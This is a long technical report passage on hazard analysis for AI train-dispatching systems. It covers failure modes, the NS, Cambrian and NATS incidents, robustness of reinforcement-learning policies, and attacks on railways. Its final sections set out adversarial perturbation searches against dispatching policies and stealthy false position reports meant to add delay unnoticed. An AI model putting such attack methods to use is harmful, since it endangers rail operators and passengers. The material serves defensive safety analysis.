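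In a control diagram for this command, the command passes from the AI system through the dispatcher, the signal setter and the interlocking to the signals and the driver. Feedback returns through track detection, position reports and the control-room screens. Real disruptions involve more people. *Use case specification and requirement specification for disruption management* (Pietranera, Esposito and colleagues, 2024) notes that several operators handle critical events and have to coordinate with each other and with outside parties such as the emergency services.

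The table applies the four types of unsafe command to this recommendation, first with the protection working and then after a signal failure, when staff authorise trains by radio.

| Recommendation | Protection working | Signal failed |
|---|---|---|
| Given when wrong | A arrives at 10:06, so the total delay is 14 minutes instead of 12 | B is already on the single track when the dispatcher tells A to pass the signal at stop |
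| Not given | Both trains wait until someone notices at 10:08, for a total delay of 18 minutes | Two members of staff assume that there is no conflict, and each authorises a train |
| Given too late | The signal setter reverses the order at 10:05, for a total delay of 16 minutes | B's driver already has permission to enter when A's driver receives it too |
| Withdrawn too soon | B goes first after all, for a total delay of 12 minutes instead of 8 | The conflict disappears from the screen while A is still on the single track, and the dispatcher lets B in |

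In the late case, the signal setter has already set B's route and has to cancel it. Suppose the interlocking keeps that route locked for two more minutes in case B is too close to stop. A then enters at 10:07, seven minutes late, and B at 10:14, nine minutes late. The advice was right at 10:00, but by 10:05 it is wrong because following it causes sixteen minutes of total delay, compared with twelve if B continues.

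The same AI mistakes have far more serious consequences in the right-hand column than in the left. Yu and colleagues distinguish between *functional* roles, in which AI performs tasks unrelated to safety, and *safety-critical* roles. A dispatching tool can move from the first role to the second when a signal fails, and a railway that classifies the tool only once, for normal operation, will miss the change.

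The last step of STPA is to explain how each unsafe command could arise. A conflict might vanish from the screen because train A's position reports stop and the software deletes any train that hasn't reported for a minute. The analysts can then require that a train without recent reports stay on the screen, marked as possibly occupying the track ahead of its last known position. The dispatcher should also be required to confirm with A's driver that the whole train has left the section before letting train B in. Both rules apply however the AI system reaches its decisions, so STPA is useful even when nobody can explain how a trained model works internally.

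### Failure modes from input to screen

The first failures can occur in the position data. A train running at 100 km/h covers five kilometres in three minutes, so a three-minute-old report can place it on the wrong side of a junction. If a report is missing, the software has to estimate the position, keep the old one or leave the train out, and each choice can lead to a different bad plan.

The track model can also be out of date. Suppose construction work has shortened a passing track from 700 metres to 500, but the model still has the old length. The software sends a 650-metre freight train there to let another train pass, and the freight train's last 150 metres stay on the main line. Track detection registers the rear of the train and the interlocking holds the other train, so there is no collision, but neither train can pass the other.

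Even with correct data, a reinforcement-learning system may optimize for the wrong goal because its reward leaves something out. Suppose B's driver has to take over another train, and B's five-minute delay makes that train ten minutes late. Sending A first now causes 18 minutes of delay in total, while sending B first still causes 12. A policy trained with a reward that covers only A and B will keep recommending that A go first, and more training will not correct this.

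Unfamiliar situations cause a different kind of error. The policy may have learned to handle late trains and blocked tracks separately, but never a blocked track during a shortage of drivers. It will still produce a recommendation, which may look as confident as any other unless developers add a way to recognise unfamiliar inputs.

A plan can also be feasible at every step and still end in deadlock. On a single-track line with one two-track passing place in the middle, the software might send two eastbound trains into the passing place, one on each track, and then let a westbound train leave the eastern end of the line. The eastbound trains would then need the track occupied by the westbound train, and the westbound train would need one of theirs. The interlocking would not reject any of these moves, because each train enters a free section. To avoid the deadlock, the software has to look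 several moves ahead or apply a separate check before it lets the westbound train leave.

An optimiser can miss a problem that arises after the end of its planning period. If it plans 20 minutes ahead and the three trains meet after 25, its plan can satisfy every constraint and have an optimality gap of zero. By the time a later run detects the problem, the westbound train may already be on the single track. Dividing a line between two optimisers carries a similar risk, because each can fill its own tracks with trains that the other has no room for.

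The software may also run out of time, in which case ADA-PMB gives no recommendations. This is safer than showing a poor plan, but an empty window could mean either that there is no conflict or that the software found no answer in time. Dispatchers need to know which, especially since heavy traffic makes both conflicts and time-outs more likely.

Finally, the dispatcher's screen can display a correct recommendation incorrectly. It might attach the recommendation to the wrong train number, or keep showing it after the software has withdrawn it. A test of the AI model's output alone will miss these errors, because they arise after the model has finished.

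Two railway incidents show how failures in this chain develop in practice. Neither involved machine learning.

### NS, April 2022: the data stayed wrong after the repair

On the morning of Sunday 3 April 2022, NS, the main Dutch passenger train operator, lost track of its trains and crews. COT's *Digitaal gestrand* (2022), an evaluation by a Dutch crisis-management institute, traces the problem to a load balancer, a device that distributes network traffic between servers. The device had probably malfunctioned but reported no error, and connections seemed to work intermittently. According to Bell Labs Consulting's *Dutch Railways Resilience Audit* (2022), NS did not monitor for this type of fault, and it did not trigger the automatic switch to the backup systems. Specialists made the switch by hand about three hours later.

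Trains kept running for most of that time because the timetable still worked. NS could no longer reschedule them, but this mattered only once something else went wrong. At about 11:00, staff in the national control centre agreed to stop traffic if an incident occurred, since trains would otherwise get stuck in places where passengers could not get off. At 11:54 an overhead wire broke near Hoofddorp, on one of the busiest parts of the network. Utrecht and Schiphol stations soon had no room for incoming trains, and stuck trains blocked the nearby tracks.

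Staff deliberately stopped the trains at around noon, so it is slightly misleading to say that a computer failure stopped them. COT considers the decision unavoidable. International trains and regional operators continued to run. COT adds that NS services would probably have jammed at the next change of shift even without the broken wire, because nobody could rearrange the crews. A dispatching system whose reward does not account for crews could cause a smaller version of the same problem.

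The servers and network were working again by 12:38, after a three-hour repair, but at about 14:05 staff noticed that the systems still showed cancelled trains as running. NS had received no timetable changes from the infrastructure manager since 9:37, and the missing messages no longer existed. NS requested a complete new traffic plan, but errors in its own software prevented the plan from loading at about 15:00. Specialists then corrected the data by hand and finished at about 21:10, eight and a half hours after the technical repair.

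NS's systems managed vehicles and crews, so the incident is not direct evidence about software that decides the order of trains, but such software depends on the same kind of timetable messages. If an AI system had used the NS data at 13:00, it would have kept tracks free for trains that did not exist, even though every message it received would have had the correct format. A HAZOP team could find this failure by applying the guide word "part of" to the traffic plan after a restart. This check is easier to think of after the event, but a railway could now add it to its standard questions for any system that restarts.

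### The Cambrian line, October 2017: a false confirmation

The Cambrian lines in Wales have no signals or speed signs beside the track. A computer called the *radio block centre* sends each train its movement authority and speed limits, which appear on a display in the cab. A second system, GEST, stores temporary speed restrictions, sends them to the radio block centre and shows signallers which ones are in force.

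Just after 23:00 on 19 October 2017, the radio block centre restarted itself. It did this 10 to 12 times a year as a safe response to situations its programmers had not foreseen. Each restart erased the temporary restrictions, which GEST was supposed to send again. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), explains that this time one *thread* of the GEST program (a part that runs alongside the others) had stopped.

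The same thread also updated the signallers' screen. Because it had stopped, the screen still showed the restrictions from before the restart, with green flags marking them as active. Signallers had to compare the screen with a printed list before reopening the line, and the two matched. GEST also had its own check that should have kept the line locked if the data disagreed, but the same failure left the unlock button active.

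Three trains ran over the affected line the next morning without any driver reporting a problem. The fourth went through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h. The restriction was meant to give people at a level crossing enough time to see an approaching train. At 80 km/h, their warning would have been seven and a half seconds instead of 20. The driver then reported the fault, and there was no accident.

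RAIB believes a corrupted database probably caused the thread to stop. It could not confirm this because staff deleted the database and overwrote some of the logs while restoring the service.

The developers had recorded this hazard in their log as a failure to apply or display restrictions correctly, and they required the screen always to agree with the data in the radio block centre. Train speed supervision had to meet SIL 4, but GEST was designed only to SIL 2, so the designers relied on the signallers' visual check to make up the difference. That check could work only if the screen received its data independently of the upload. Nobody wrote that down as a requirement, and the programmers used one thread for both. The relevant test did not cover a stopped thread, and neither Network Rail, which owns the line, nor the independent safety assessor noticed the omission.

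GEST had alarms for broken connections. Two other threads exchanged messages with the radio block centre and the signallers' terminal every half second to check the links. When the thread that should have passed the restrictions between the two systems stopped, no alarm sounded because the links still worked.

An FMEA with a single row for the GEST server would probably have missed this, because a standby server could take over if the whole server failed. The analysts would have needed a row for each thread. STPA is more likely to find the problem because analysts trace commands and feedback through the system, and here both passed through one component. But the diagram they use has to show how the software was actually built, because one based on the designers' intentions would have shown two separate paths.

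An AI dispatching tool could repeat this failure if the dispatcher checks its recommendations on a screen that uses the same database. If the database wrongly shows a track as free, the tool will plan a train onto it and the screen will appear to confirm the plan. The dispatcher needs at least one source of information that does not pass through the same software, such as the interlocking's indication of which tracks are occupied.

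After the incident, staff re-entered the restrictions by hand following each restart and ran a test train to check them. They later replaced this with a second restart and an independent check of the data log. RAIB also recommended a permanent technical solution that would meet SIL 4. The British rail regulator reported the status of that recommendation as closed in a letter (Stewart, 2024).

### Testing the list against a catalogue of AI problems

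The failures at NS and on the Cambrian line could happen in any software. To find failures specific to AI, analysts can compare their list with a published catalogue. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) uses one to build safety arguments. It defines an *AI safety concern* as an underlying issue specific to AI that may make a system less safe. In its worked example, the track detector of a driverless regional train classifies each pixel of a camera image as track or not track. The table applies the seven concerns named in the paper to dispatching.

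| Concern | Possible form in dispatching | Covered by the list above? |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of robustness | A small error in a train's position reverses the recommended order | Yes |
| Inadequate specification of operating conditions | Nobody has decided whether the tool may give advice after a signal failure | Partly |
| Poor model design choice | The system looks too few minutes ahead to detect a deadlock | Partly |
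| Inaccurate data labels | A model learns from recorded decisions that were poor ones | No |
| Problems with synthetic data | A policy exploits a simulator in which trains brake unrealistically well | No |
| Data drift | A new timetable makes patterns from past traffic misleading | No |
| Lack of explainability | The dispatcher cannot see which assumption led to "let train A go first" | No |

Most of the gaps arise because the list follows a recommendation from input to screen while the system is running. It therefore leaves out mistakes made during training and changes after approval. A hazard analysis for an AI system should also cover the training data, the simulator and the period after installation.

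Schnitzer and colleagues break each concern down into requirements that are either met or not. For synthetic data, one requirement is that the detector perform about equally well on real and simulated images:

|*P*(real) − *P*(simulated)| ≤ ε

Here *P* is a performance score and ε is the largest difference the experts accept. For the track detector, the score measures how much the predicted track area overlaps the true one. Similar scores could be a coincidence of the chosen images, so a second requirement compares the activity inside the neural network on real and simulated images. If the activity differs greatly, good results on simulated images are weaker evidence about performance on real ones.

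This test is harder to apply to dispatching, because a detector's output doesn't change the recorded camera images, whereas a dispatching decision changes what happens next. Suppose the railway replays a real day on which train B went first, and the policy sends train A first. From that moment, the recording no longer shows what would have happened, and the railway needs a simulator to continue. It can check the simulator by giving it the decisions that dispatchers actually made and seeing whether it reproduces the recorded delays. A close match supports using the simulator for decisions similar to past ones, but much less for unusual decisions that only the policy would make.

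For robustness, Schnitzer and colleagues list the conditions the detector must cope with, such as bad weather or dirt on the lens, and set a minimum score for each. A railway could do the same for dispatching with delayed position reports, missing trains and outdated track data. Separate minimum scores matter because a good average can hide a failure in one condition. Schnitzer and colleagues also call for searching for weaknesses not on the list. They leave out deliberate attacks because the train project judged them very unlikely, but a networked control centre would need its own assessment of that risk.

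Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that meeting all these requirements does not give the probability that a system will cause harm. Experts must choose the thresholds, and the requirements together may not fully cover the original concern.

### What the methods miss in learned systems

FMEA depends on dividing a system into parts that fail in known ways. A neural network has a large number of trained values, none of which is responsible for a particular decision the way the stopped thread in GEST was responsible for the upload. Analysts can write "recommends the wrong order" in one row of the table, but they cannot list the situations in which this will happen. Often no part has failed when it does, because the network is doing what its training produced.

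HAZOP is limited by the number of possible situations. If each of 20 trains can be on time, slightly late or very late, there are 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. For trains A and B, a short calculation shows that the best order changes when A arrives after 10:05. A learned policy has similar thresholds across all 20 trains, but nobody knows where they are. A team examining one deviation at a time has little chance of finding a bad decision that depends on five small delays at once.

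Likelihood is also difficult to estimate. As Yu and colleagues explain, engineers often treat the failure rate of conventional software as impossible to quantify, because its failures come from design errors rather than wear. A learned component has a measurable error rate, but many of its hazards come from inputs that its developers did not consider in training.

If a policy chooses the wrong order in 1 of every 1,000 test conflicts, and the control centre handles 200 conflicts a day, the expected number of errors is about 73 a year, or one every five days. But if all the errors occur when snow closes a particular junction, there may be none for months and then dozens in one afternoon, when staff have the least time to catch them. If the test set contained no snow, the measured rate can't be used to predict how often the policy will fail in those conditions.

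STPA suits learned systems better because analysts can identify unsafe commands without knowing how the policy works. They can establish that the AI system must never recommend sending a train into a section where people are working, but they need tests and a separate check on the output to find out whether the policy will do so, and how often.

Retraining creates another gap, similar to one on the Cambrian line. According to RAIB, the safety argument for GEST relied on a French high-speed project that was still in development. The French project later began storing temporary restrictions in memory that survives a restart, so its track maintenance staff would not have to verify them after each restart. The Cambrian line kept the old design and a safety argument based on a product that had since changed. When developers retrain a dispatching policy, the analysis of its servers and screens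 may still apply, but they have to search again for the situations the new policy handles badly, including those the previous version handled well.

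## Keeping decisions sound when inputs are unexpected

To search for situations that a policy handles badly, testers can start from one it handles well and change the input until the decision changes. Write π(*s*) for the decision at input *s*. The decision is *stable* at *s* within a distance ε if

π(*s*′) = π(*s*) for every input *s*′ with *d*(*s*, *s*′) ≤ ε

Here *d* measures how far apart two inputs are, for example in minutes of delay. The *margin* is the distance from *s* to the nearest point where the decision changes.

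If train A is *a* minutes late, sending it before train B causes 2*a* + 2 minutes of delay, while sending B first causes 12, so the best order changes at *a* = 5. In the latest report, A is 3 minutes late, so the decision to send A first has a margin of 2 minutes.

The size of the margin depends on which inputs can be wrong. Suppose B is running late too, by *b* minutes. The total delay is then 12 + 2*b* if B goes first, and still 2*a* + 2 if A goes first, as long as *b* is no more than *a* + 2. The best order changes when *a* − *b* reaches 5. With *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, A's report alone could be wrong by 4 minutes before the order should change. If both reports can be wrong, the order should change once A is 2 minutes later than reported and B is 2 minutes earlier. One supplier could claim a margin of four minutes and another a margin of two for the same software, so a safety case has to state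 how it measures the distance between reported and actual delays.

A stable decision can still be a bad one. A program that always sends A first is stable, but if A is half an hour late, B waits 32 minutes. Conversely, a wrong choice close to *a* = 5 does little harm because both orders cause about the same delay there. Each further minute of error adds two minutes of avoidable delay.

A recommendation that keeps changing is more of a nuisance. If A's reported delay goes from 4.9 to 5.1 minutes and back to 4.9, the advice will reverse each time. The software can prevent this by keeping its recommendation until a different order would save at least two minutes. With this rule, it switches to B at *a* = 6 and back to A at *a* = 4.

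A learned policy has no formula that gives the margin, and busy traffic has too many combinations of delays to test them all. Testers therefore have to take a sample, which can reveal an unstable decision but cannot show that there are none. Random samples are also an easier test than the worst combination, which an attacker would look for.

Delays can be measured in minutes, but there is no obvious distance between an open track and a closed one, or between two train numbers. Developers therefore need different remedies for noisy or missing data, for rare but known disruptions, and for situations absent from the training data.

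### Noisy and missing data

When a position report is slightly wrong, the policy faces a familiar situation but has an inaccurate input. An *uncertainty estimate* shows the policy or the dispatcher how large the error might be. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report on an EU-funded project covering railways, power grids and air traffic, names two techniques for this. *Evidential networks* are neural networks that estimate how much evidence supports each prediction. *Conformal prediction* uses past errors to calculate a range for each prediction. The report gives no error rates for either technique.

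Suppose a railway sorts the errors of 99 past forecasts for trains like A from smallest to largest, and the 90th is 2.5 minutes. Conformal prediction then puts A's delay at 3 ± 2.5 minutes, or between 0.5 and 5.5. Ranges built this way contain the true value at least 90 per cent of the time on average. This range includes 5 minutes, where the best order changes, so the screen should show that the best order is uncertain. If the 90th error were 1.5 minutes, the range would end at 4.5 and A should go first for every delay in it.

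The 90 per cent figure holds only if today's conditions resemble those in which the railway collected the 99 errors. In heavy snow, forecasts may be much worse while the range stays the same width. If reports from A are missing and the latest is five minutes old, the railway should use errors from forecasts that were also based on five-minute-old reports. This will usually give a wider range.

Another remedy is to leave some slack in the new timetable. If the software puts A first and schedules B for 10:12 instead of 10:10, the planned total delay rises from eight minutes to ten, but the plan still works if A loses another two minutes. Timetable planners call this ability to absorb further delay the timetable's robustness, which is different from the robustness of the policy that produced the timetable.

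Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Learning-Based Approach for Train Timetable Rescheduling With Robustness Guarantee*, train a neural network to provide such slack. One part of the network changes the order of trains and another changes their times. The training method is *constrained reinforcement learning*, in which the policy has to keep a second quantity within a limit while it earns its reward. In the standard form of this problem, training looks for the lowest expected delay E[*D*] among policies whose expected shortfall in robustness E[*C*] is no more than a limit *c*. A Lagrange method, the type used here, combines the two into one quantity to minimise:

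E[*D*] + λ(E[*C*] − *c*)

Training raises the weight λ while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers λ when the policy is well within the limit. The rest of the algorithm is *proximal policy optimisation*, a common reinforcement-learning method that changes the policy in small steps.

In tests on problems of realistic size, the trained network produced new timetables within seconds, and Yue and colleagues report "a fine balance" between efficiency and robustness. The "guarantee" is weaker than the title suggests, because the constraint applies to an average over many scenarios, without ensuring that any individual timetable meets it. For example, nine timetables with no shortfall and a tenth that is ten minutes short would satisfy a limit of one minute on the average shortfall. Training may also end with the limit slightly exceeded.

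A *chance constraint* comes closer to what a dispatcher would expect from the word. It requires a plan to hold with at least a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. *A Two-Stage Hybrid Heuristic Algorithm for Chance-Constrained Robust Railway Trains Timetable Rescheduling*, by Wang, Dai and colleagues, takes this approach, based on recorded differences between actual and scheduled arrival times. The probability is only as reliable as those records, so snow is a problem here too.

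### Rare disruptions and unseen lines

A blocked line is rare but foreseeable, so developers can simulate it as often as they like. They usually randomise the details so that the policy does not simply memorise one blockage. Kubosawa, Onishi and colleagues (2022), in *Railway Operation Rescheduling System via Dynamic Simulation and Reinforcement Learning*, did this on a simulated double-track line in the Tokyo area with 26 stations and 16 trains, varying the place, time and length of the blockage between training runs. The policy made only the major decisions, such as whether a train should turn back before the blockage, and fixed rules handled platforms and departures.

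In the test, trains that followed the original timetable queued between stations on either side of the blockage. When the policy controlled the trains, they turned back and kept running on the open sections. The original timetable is a weak baseline, since no dispatcher would leave it unchanged, and the evaluation covers only one interruption. Kubosawa and colleagues warn that a policy can be expected to do well in situations close to those in its training, but that this is generally not guaranteed elsewhere.

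Tests of an earlier method from the group behind the "robustness guarantee" give a better idea of what happens outside the training conditions. In *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Train Timetable Rescheduling with Graph Representation*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024) trained policies on cases with 10 trains and 10 stations on a simulated high-speed railway. They trained one policy only with initial delays of up to an hour, then tested it with delays of up to three hours and with as many as 30 trains and 20 stations. The table shows the average total delay in minutes over 100 cases, counting each train's delay at every station.

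| Method, with delays of up to three hours | 10 trains, 10 stations | 30 trains, 20 stations |
|---|---|---|
| Best plans found by a slow optimiser | 4,014 | 9,293 |
| Policy trained on delays of up to one hour | 6,073 | 12,869 |
| Policy trained on delays of up to three hours | 4,711 | 24,849 |
| Policy trained on a mixture | 4,260 | 12,611 |
| Mixture, improved by a short search | 4,187 | 11,576 |
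| First come, first served | 4,792 | 24,346 |

Compared with the best plans for the smaller problem, the policy trained only on short delays caused 51 per cent more delay when used outside its training conditions, while the simple rule of first come, first served caused 19 per cent more.

Training only on the harder cases helped on the smaller problem, but on the larger one the resulting policy did slightly worse than first come, first served. The best policy was trained first on short delays and then on a mixture in which four out of five cases still had short delays. The training included an extra term to keep it from losing what it had already learned, but with 30 trains it was only 2 per cent better than the policy trained only on short delays.

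Whether a learned policy beats an optimiser depends on how severe the disruption is. With delays of up to an hour, a commercial optimiser found the best plan in every case, taking about 25 seconds on the largest problem. With longer delays and 30 trains, it needed almost 19 minutes on average. When it had to stop after about ten seconds, its plans had 19,874 minutes of delay, compared with the 11,576 minutes that the best policy and the short search achieved in six seconds. The case for a learned policy is therefore strongest in severe disruption, where training data are also hardest to get.

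Randomised training helps only if the situations it produces could actually occur, and the tests are weak in this respect. To imitate different types of train, Yue and colleagues set minimum running times at random between 30 and 100 per cent of the original values. Few real trains can cover a section in a third of the usual time, so some of the simulated trains could probably recover from delays too easily.

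The larger cases also do not represent a new railway, because the researchers generated them all from a limited set of real timetables. *Reinforcement learning for train timetable rescheduling under perturbation* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports promising results on new disruptions on a Chinese high-speed corridor, but only when these shared the affected place and either the start time or the duration. Older methods are more limited still. *Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization of Train Timetable Rescheduling* (Shi, Dai and colleagues) points out that *Q-learning*, which stores a value for each combination of situation and action in a table, generalises poorly and has to retrain that table.

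None of these studies shows that a policy trained for one real line works on another. A railway that has approved a policy for Stuttgart should therefore test it again from the start before using it in Munich, or before using it to handle a blockage at a station where it was never trained on one.

### Situations absent from training

Developers cannot include a situation in training if they did not anticipate it. The remaining option is to detect that the input is unusual and stop relying on the policy.

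A detector can compare the current traffic with the nearest situations in the training data and raise an alarm if the difference is too large. Developers can also train several policies from different random starting points and compare their choices. If three of five policies would send train A first and two would send train B, training has probably not established which should go first. Agreement is weaker evidence that a choice is sound, since all five policies learned from the same simulator and may share its errors.

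Detectors can only check the data they receive. If a track is blocked during a shortage of drivers and the inputs do not include crew data, the detector will treat it as an ordinary blockage. Unusual combinations are also hard to detect, because each train's delay may be common even when the pattern across all 20 trains is new.

False alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be. Suppose a control centre handles 200 conflicts a day, of which 1 in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 90 per cent of those but also flags 1 per cent of ordinary conflicts. It will raise about two false alarms a day and a correct one every five or six days. Only about 1 alarm in 12 is correct, and dispatchers may soon start to ignore the alarms. A less sensitive setting would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the unfamiliar conflicts.

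After an alarm, the software can hand over to a simple rule such as first come, first served. This rule is ideal for trains A and B, because A arrives before B exactly when *a* is below 5. On a busy line, however, it ignores knock-on effects, and in the tests with 30 trains it caused 2.6 times the delay of the best plans. This extra delay may be acceptable for half an hour if staff can predict what the rule will do.

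Some simple rules are unusable as fallbacks. Yue and colleagues found that keeping trains in their timetabled order, which sounds safer than first come, first served, almost never produced a workable plan when delays were long, because stations ran out of tracks. A railway should therefore test its fallback rule in the disruptions likely to trigger it. It should also decide in advance which conflicts go to a person and check how many a person can handle, because staff capacity quickly became the limit in British air traffic control in 2023.

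### One flight plan stops two computers

At 08:32 on 28 August 2023, a NATS computer at the Swanwick control centre in southern England received a flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris. NATS controls most air traffic over the UK, and the computer extracted the part of each route that crosses British airspace and passed it to air traffic controllers. Within about 20 seconds, the computer and its backup had both stopped. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by an expert panel for the Civil Aviation Authority, the British regulator, estimates that the failure affected over 700,000 people and likely cost £75 million to £100 million.

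The flight plan was valid. Routes consist of *waypoints*, places with short codes, and the European flight-planning system had added extra waypoints before forwarding the plan, as it normally does. The NATS software found the point where the aircraft would leave British airspace, then looked for it in the airline's original plan. Neither that point nor the next waypoint was there. The one after that was Deauville in France, with the code DVL. The original plan also contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

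The software had the aircraft leaving British airspace long before entering it. The program could not resolve this, so it shut itself down to avoid sending wrong data to controllers. The backup took over, read the same flight plan and shut down for the same reason.

The two computers had separate power supplies and data feeds and stood in separate rooms, but they ran identical software. This arrangement protects well against hardware failures. If each computer is down for one hour in a thousand, and the breakdowns are independent, both will be down together for about one hour in a million. But if one computer cannot process a particular input, the other cannot either, so the backup adds no protection against such inputs.

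Controllers still had four hours of stored flight data, and staff could enter plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800 in a busy period. NATS restricted flights from 11:00 until 18:03. The panel found no reports of safety incidents resulting directly from the failure, but service was severely disrupted. NATS estimated that it would need about 200 extra staff to replace 80 per cent of the automatic capacity, and they would also make more errors. A railway that relies on dispatchers to take over from AI likewise has to work out how many conflicts they can resolve in an hour.

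The repair took hours partly because whenever engineers reconnected the system, the message queue resent the same flight plan and the software stopped again. They asked the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, for help more than four hours after the failure, and the company estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes.

In its preliminary report, NATS (2023) states that the system had processed more than 15 million flight plans since October 2018 without losing both computers. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds. If every plan is equally likely to cause a shutdown, 15 million successes show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the chance per plan is below about 1 in 5 million. At roughly 3 million plans a year, that still allows a shutdown about every 20 months.

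The design document had required the software to handle duplicate waypoint codes, but the programmers missed that logic. NATS and Frequentis Comsoft told the panel that nobody could reasonably have found this combination of circumstances before the system went into use. However, a test written directly from the requirement might have exposed the omission even if nobody had foreseen this particular flight.

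The panel also argued that the software should have set the flight plan aside and continued with the others. NATS replied that the program could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many, but the panel was not persuaded. It recommended that NATS review where it uses different software in its main and backup systems. The CAA's *Recommendations from the Independent Review of NERL’s August 2023 Flight Planning System* (2025) lists that recommendation as complete, but does not say whether any backup now runs different software.

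The failed system used conventional software, but AI has the same problem with identical copies. Two copies of a dispatching policy will normally make the same mistake on the same input. Two policies trained separately in the same simulator may too, if the simulator leaves out the situation they face. A conventional optimiser or a fixed rule is a better backup because it is less likely to fail on the same inputs as the AI policy, though it still needs correct data.

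Traffic management software cannot simply discard a faulty input about a train, because the train is still on the track. As with a train whose reports have stopped, the software should treat every section where the train might be as occupied and continue planning for the rest of the railway. It also needs an explicit check to detect the fault. The NATS software stopped because its input broke a rule that an aircraft cannot leave British airspace before entering it, and a learned policy has no such rule built in.

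## Attacks on railway systems and on the AI models inside them

The flight plan that stopped both NATS computers reached them by chance. An attacker would search for such an input deliberately or look for an easier way in. The best-known attacks on railways used easier methods. *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (Athar, Kamal and colleagues, 2026) reviews six incidents, none of which involved an AI model.

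| Incident | System reached | Train control touched? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trams in Łódź, Poland, 2008 | Trackside points | Yes | Derailment |
| San Francisco Muni, 2016 | Ticketing and scheduling computers | No | Disrupted ticketing and office functions |
| Iranian railways, 2021 | Office computers and passenger displays | Not as far as is known | Loss of passenger information and coordination |
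| Belarusian Railway, 2022 | Electronic ticketing and automated support functions | No, though the attackers claimed they could | Disrupted ticketing and support functions |
| DSB, Denmark, 2022 | A supplier's computers and its app for train drivers | Not directly | Trains stopped |
| Polish railways, August 2023 | Railway radio | Yes | Trains stopped |

In Łódź and in the Polish radio incident, equipment acted on commands without authenticating the sender. The radio command could only stop trains, so it caused delays, but the command in Łódź moved points, and a derailment followed. A main-line interlocking protects against this only if every command to the points goes through it. A maintenance connection that bypasses the interlocking weakens that protection, whether or not the system uses AI.

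The Danish incident is the most relevant to AI dispatching. It affected DSB, the Danish state train operator, without a break-in to DSB's own network, because its drivers relied on an outside supplier's app. A traffic management system that a supplier runs on its own servers would create the same dependence, unless dispatchers can work without it.

The six incidents can't show how often attackers reach train control, because Athar and colleagues chose them as illustrations. They also warn that public reports are incomplete and favour visible disruption. Less visible attacks continue, and *Japanese Railway Operators Hit with Weekend Cyber Attacks* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Tokyo Metro and Keio, two large operators in the Tokyo region, disclosed separate attacks in September 2026 that did not affect passenger travel.

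Two other events from 2026 show that radio and signalling failures can disrupt trains across much of a country. On 23 June, a failure of the railway radio system halted all trains in Germany. Engineers fixed it in about 90 minutes, and SC Media's *Nationwide GSM-R outage halts German trains* (2026) mentions no evidence of an attack. On 15 September, signalling failed at around 30 places in the Netherlands and disrupted services across much of the country, according to CNA's *Dutch rail network crippled by suspected sabotage* (2026). ABC News' *Suspected sabotage triggers a major Dutch rail outage* (2026) reports that the company that maintains the tracks treated the failure as possible sabotage. Risk assessments need to compare attacks on a dispatching model with simpler attacks on radio or signalling.

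### A false report for train A

Suppose train A is due at the single-track section at 10:00 and will arrive at 10:08, but an attacker changes its position reports so that the software expects it at 10:03. Train B is due at 10:05 and is on time. The software sends A first, which would be right if A were only three minutes late. The single track stays empty until A enters at 10:08, eight minutes late, and B follows at 10:15, ten minutes late, for a total delay of 18 minutes. With accurate reports, the software would have sent B first and the total delay would have been 12 minutes.

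The interlocking still prevents a collision because it does not use the forecast, so the attacker has caused only six minutes of delay.

Staff can avoid some of the delay if they notice the false report in time. Suppose they realise *d* minutes after 10:05 that A is still far away, and can cancel its route at once. B then enters *d* minutes late and A enters 12 + *d* minutes late, for a total of 12 + 2*d*. If they realise at 10:06, the total is 14 minutes. By 10:08, changing the order no longer reduces the total. A check that finds the false report within a minute therefore prevents most of the harm.

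To falsify train position reports, an attacker must be able to change them on their way to the traffic management system or in its database, and must keep them believable while the real train is somewhere else. The same access would usually let the attacker block the reports, which is simpler and does more harm. If false reports added six minutes of delay to each of ten conflicts a day, they would cause 60 minutes of delay a day. A stoppage that holds 100 trains for 90 minutes causes 9,000 minutes of delay, as much as 150 days of false reports.

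False reports are a better choice for an attacker who wants to stay hidden. A few extra minutes of delay a day look like ordinary bad luck, and the attacker could target one company's trains. The infrastructure manager might then face a complaint about unfair treatment without knowing what caused the delays.

Attacks that falsify a train's position are more dangerous in degraded mode, when staff authorise trains by radio, because a false position could make an occupied track look free to them.

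*Modeling and Detecting False Data Injection Attacks against Railway Traction Power Systems* (2017) examines false measurements from trains that share a power supply, where a wrong power setting on one train can affect its neighbours. Delays also spread between trains, through shared track, but the paper's electrical results do not show how many minutes of delay false data about a train's position would cause.

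### Searching for the most harmful input

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to a model's input that someone has chosen to mislead it. The attacker has to search for this change, and Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, describe two common forms of the search. One looks for the nearest input that changes the decision:

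minimise *d*(*s*, *s*′) such that π(*s*′) ≠ π(*s*)

The smallest such distance is the decision's margin. If A is actually eight minutes late, the margin is three minutes, because the best order changes when A is five minutes late. The other form sets a limit ε on the size of the change and searches within that limit for the change that most alters the model's output.

A changed output is not always a harmful one. If A is 5.1 minutes late, reversing the order costs almost nothing. Attackers of reinforcement-learning systems therefore usually try to reduce the reward itself, as Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, explain. For a single dispatching decision, the search becomes:

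minimise *R*(*s*, π(*s*′)) such that *d*(*s*, *s*′) ≤ ε

Here *s* is the real traffic, *s*′ is the policy's input, and *R* is the reward from applying the policy's decision to the real traffic.

If train A is really *a* minutes late, putting A and B in the wrong order causes 2|*a* − 5| minutes more delay than the right order. A false report that is off by at most ε minutes can reverse the order only if *a* is within ε minutes of 5, so the attacker can add at most 2ε minutes of delay. With a five-minute falsification, the worst case is ten added minutes, when A is really ten minutes late, compared with six in the example above.

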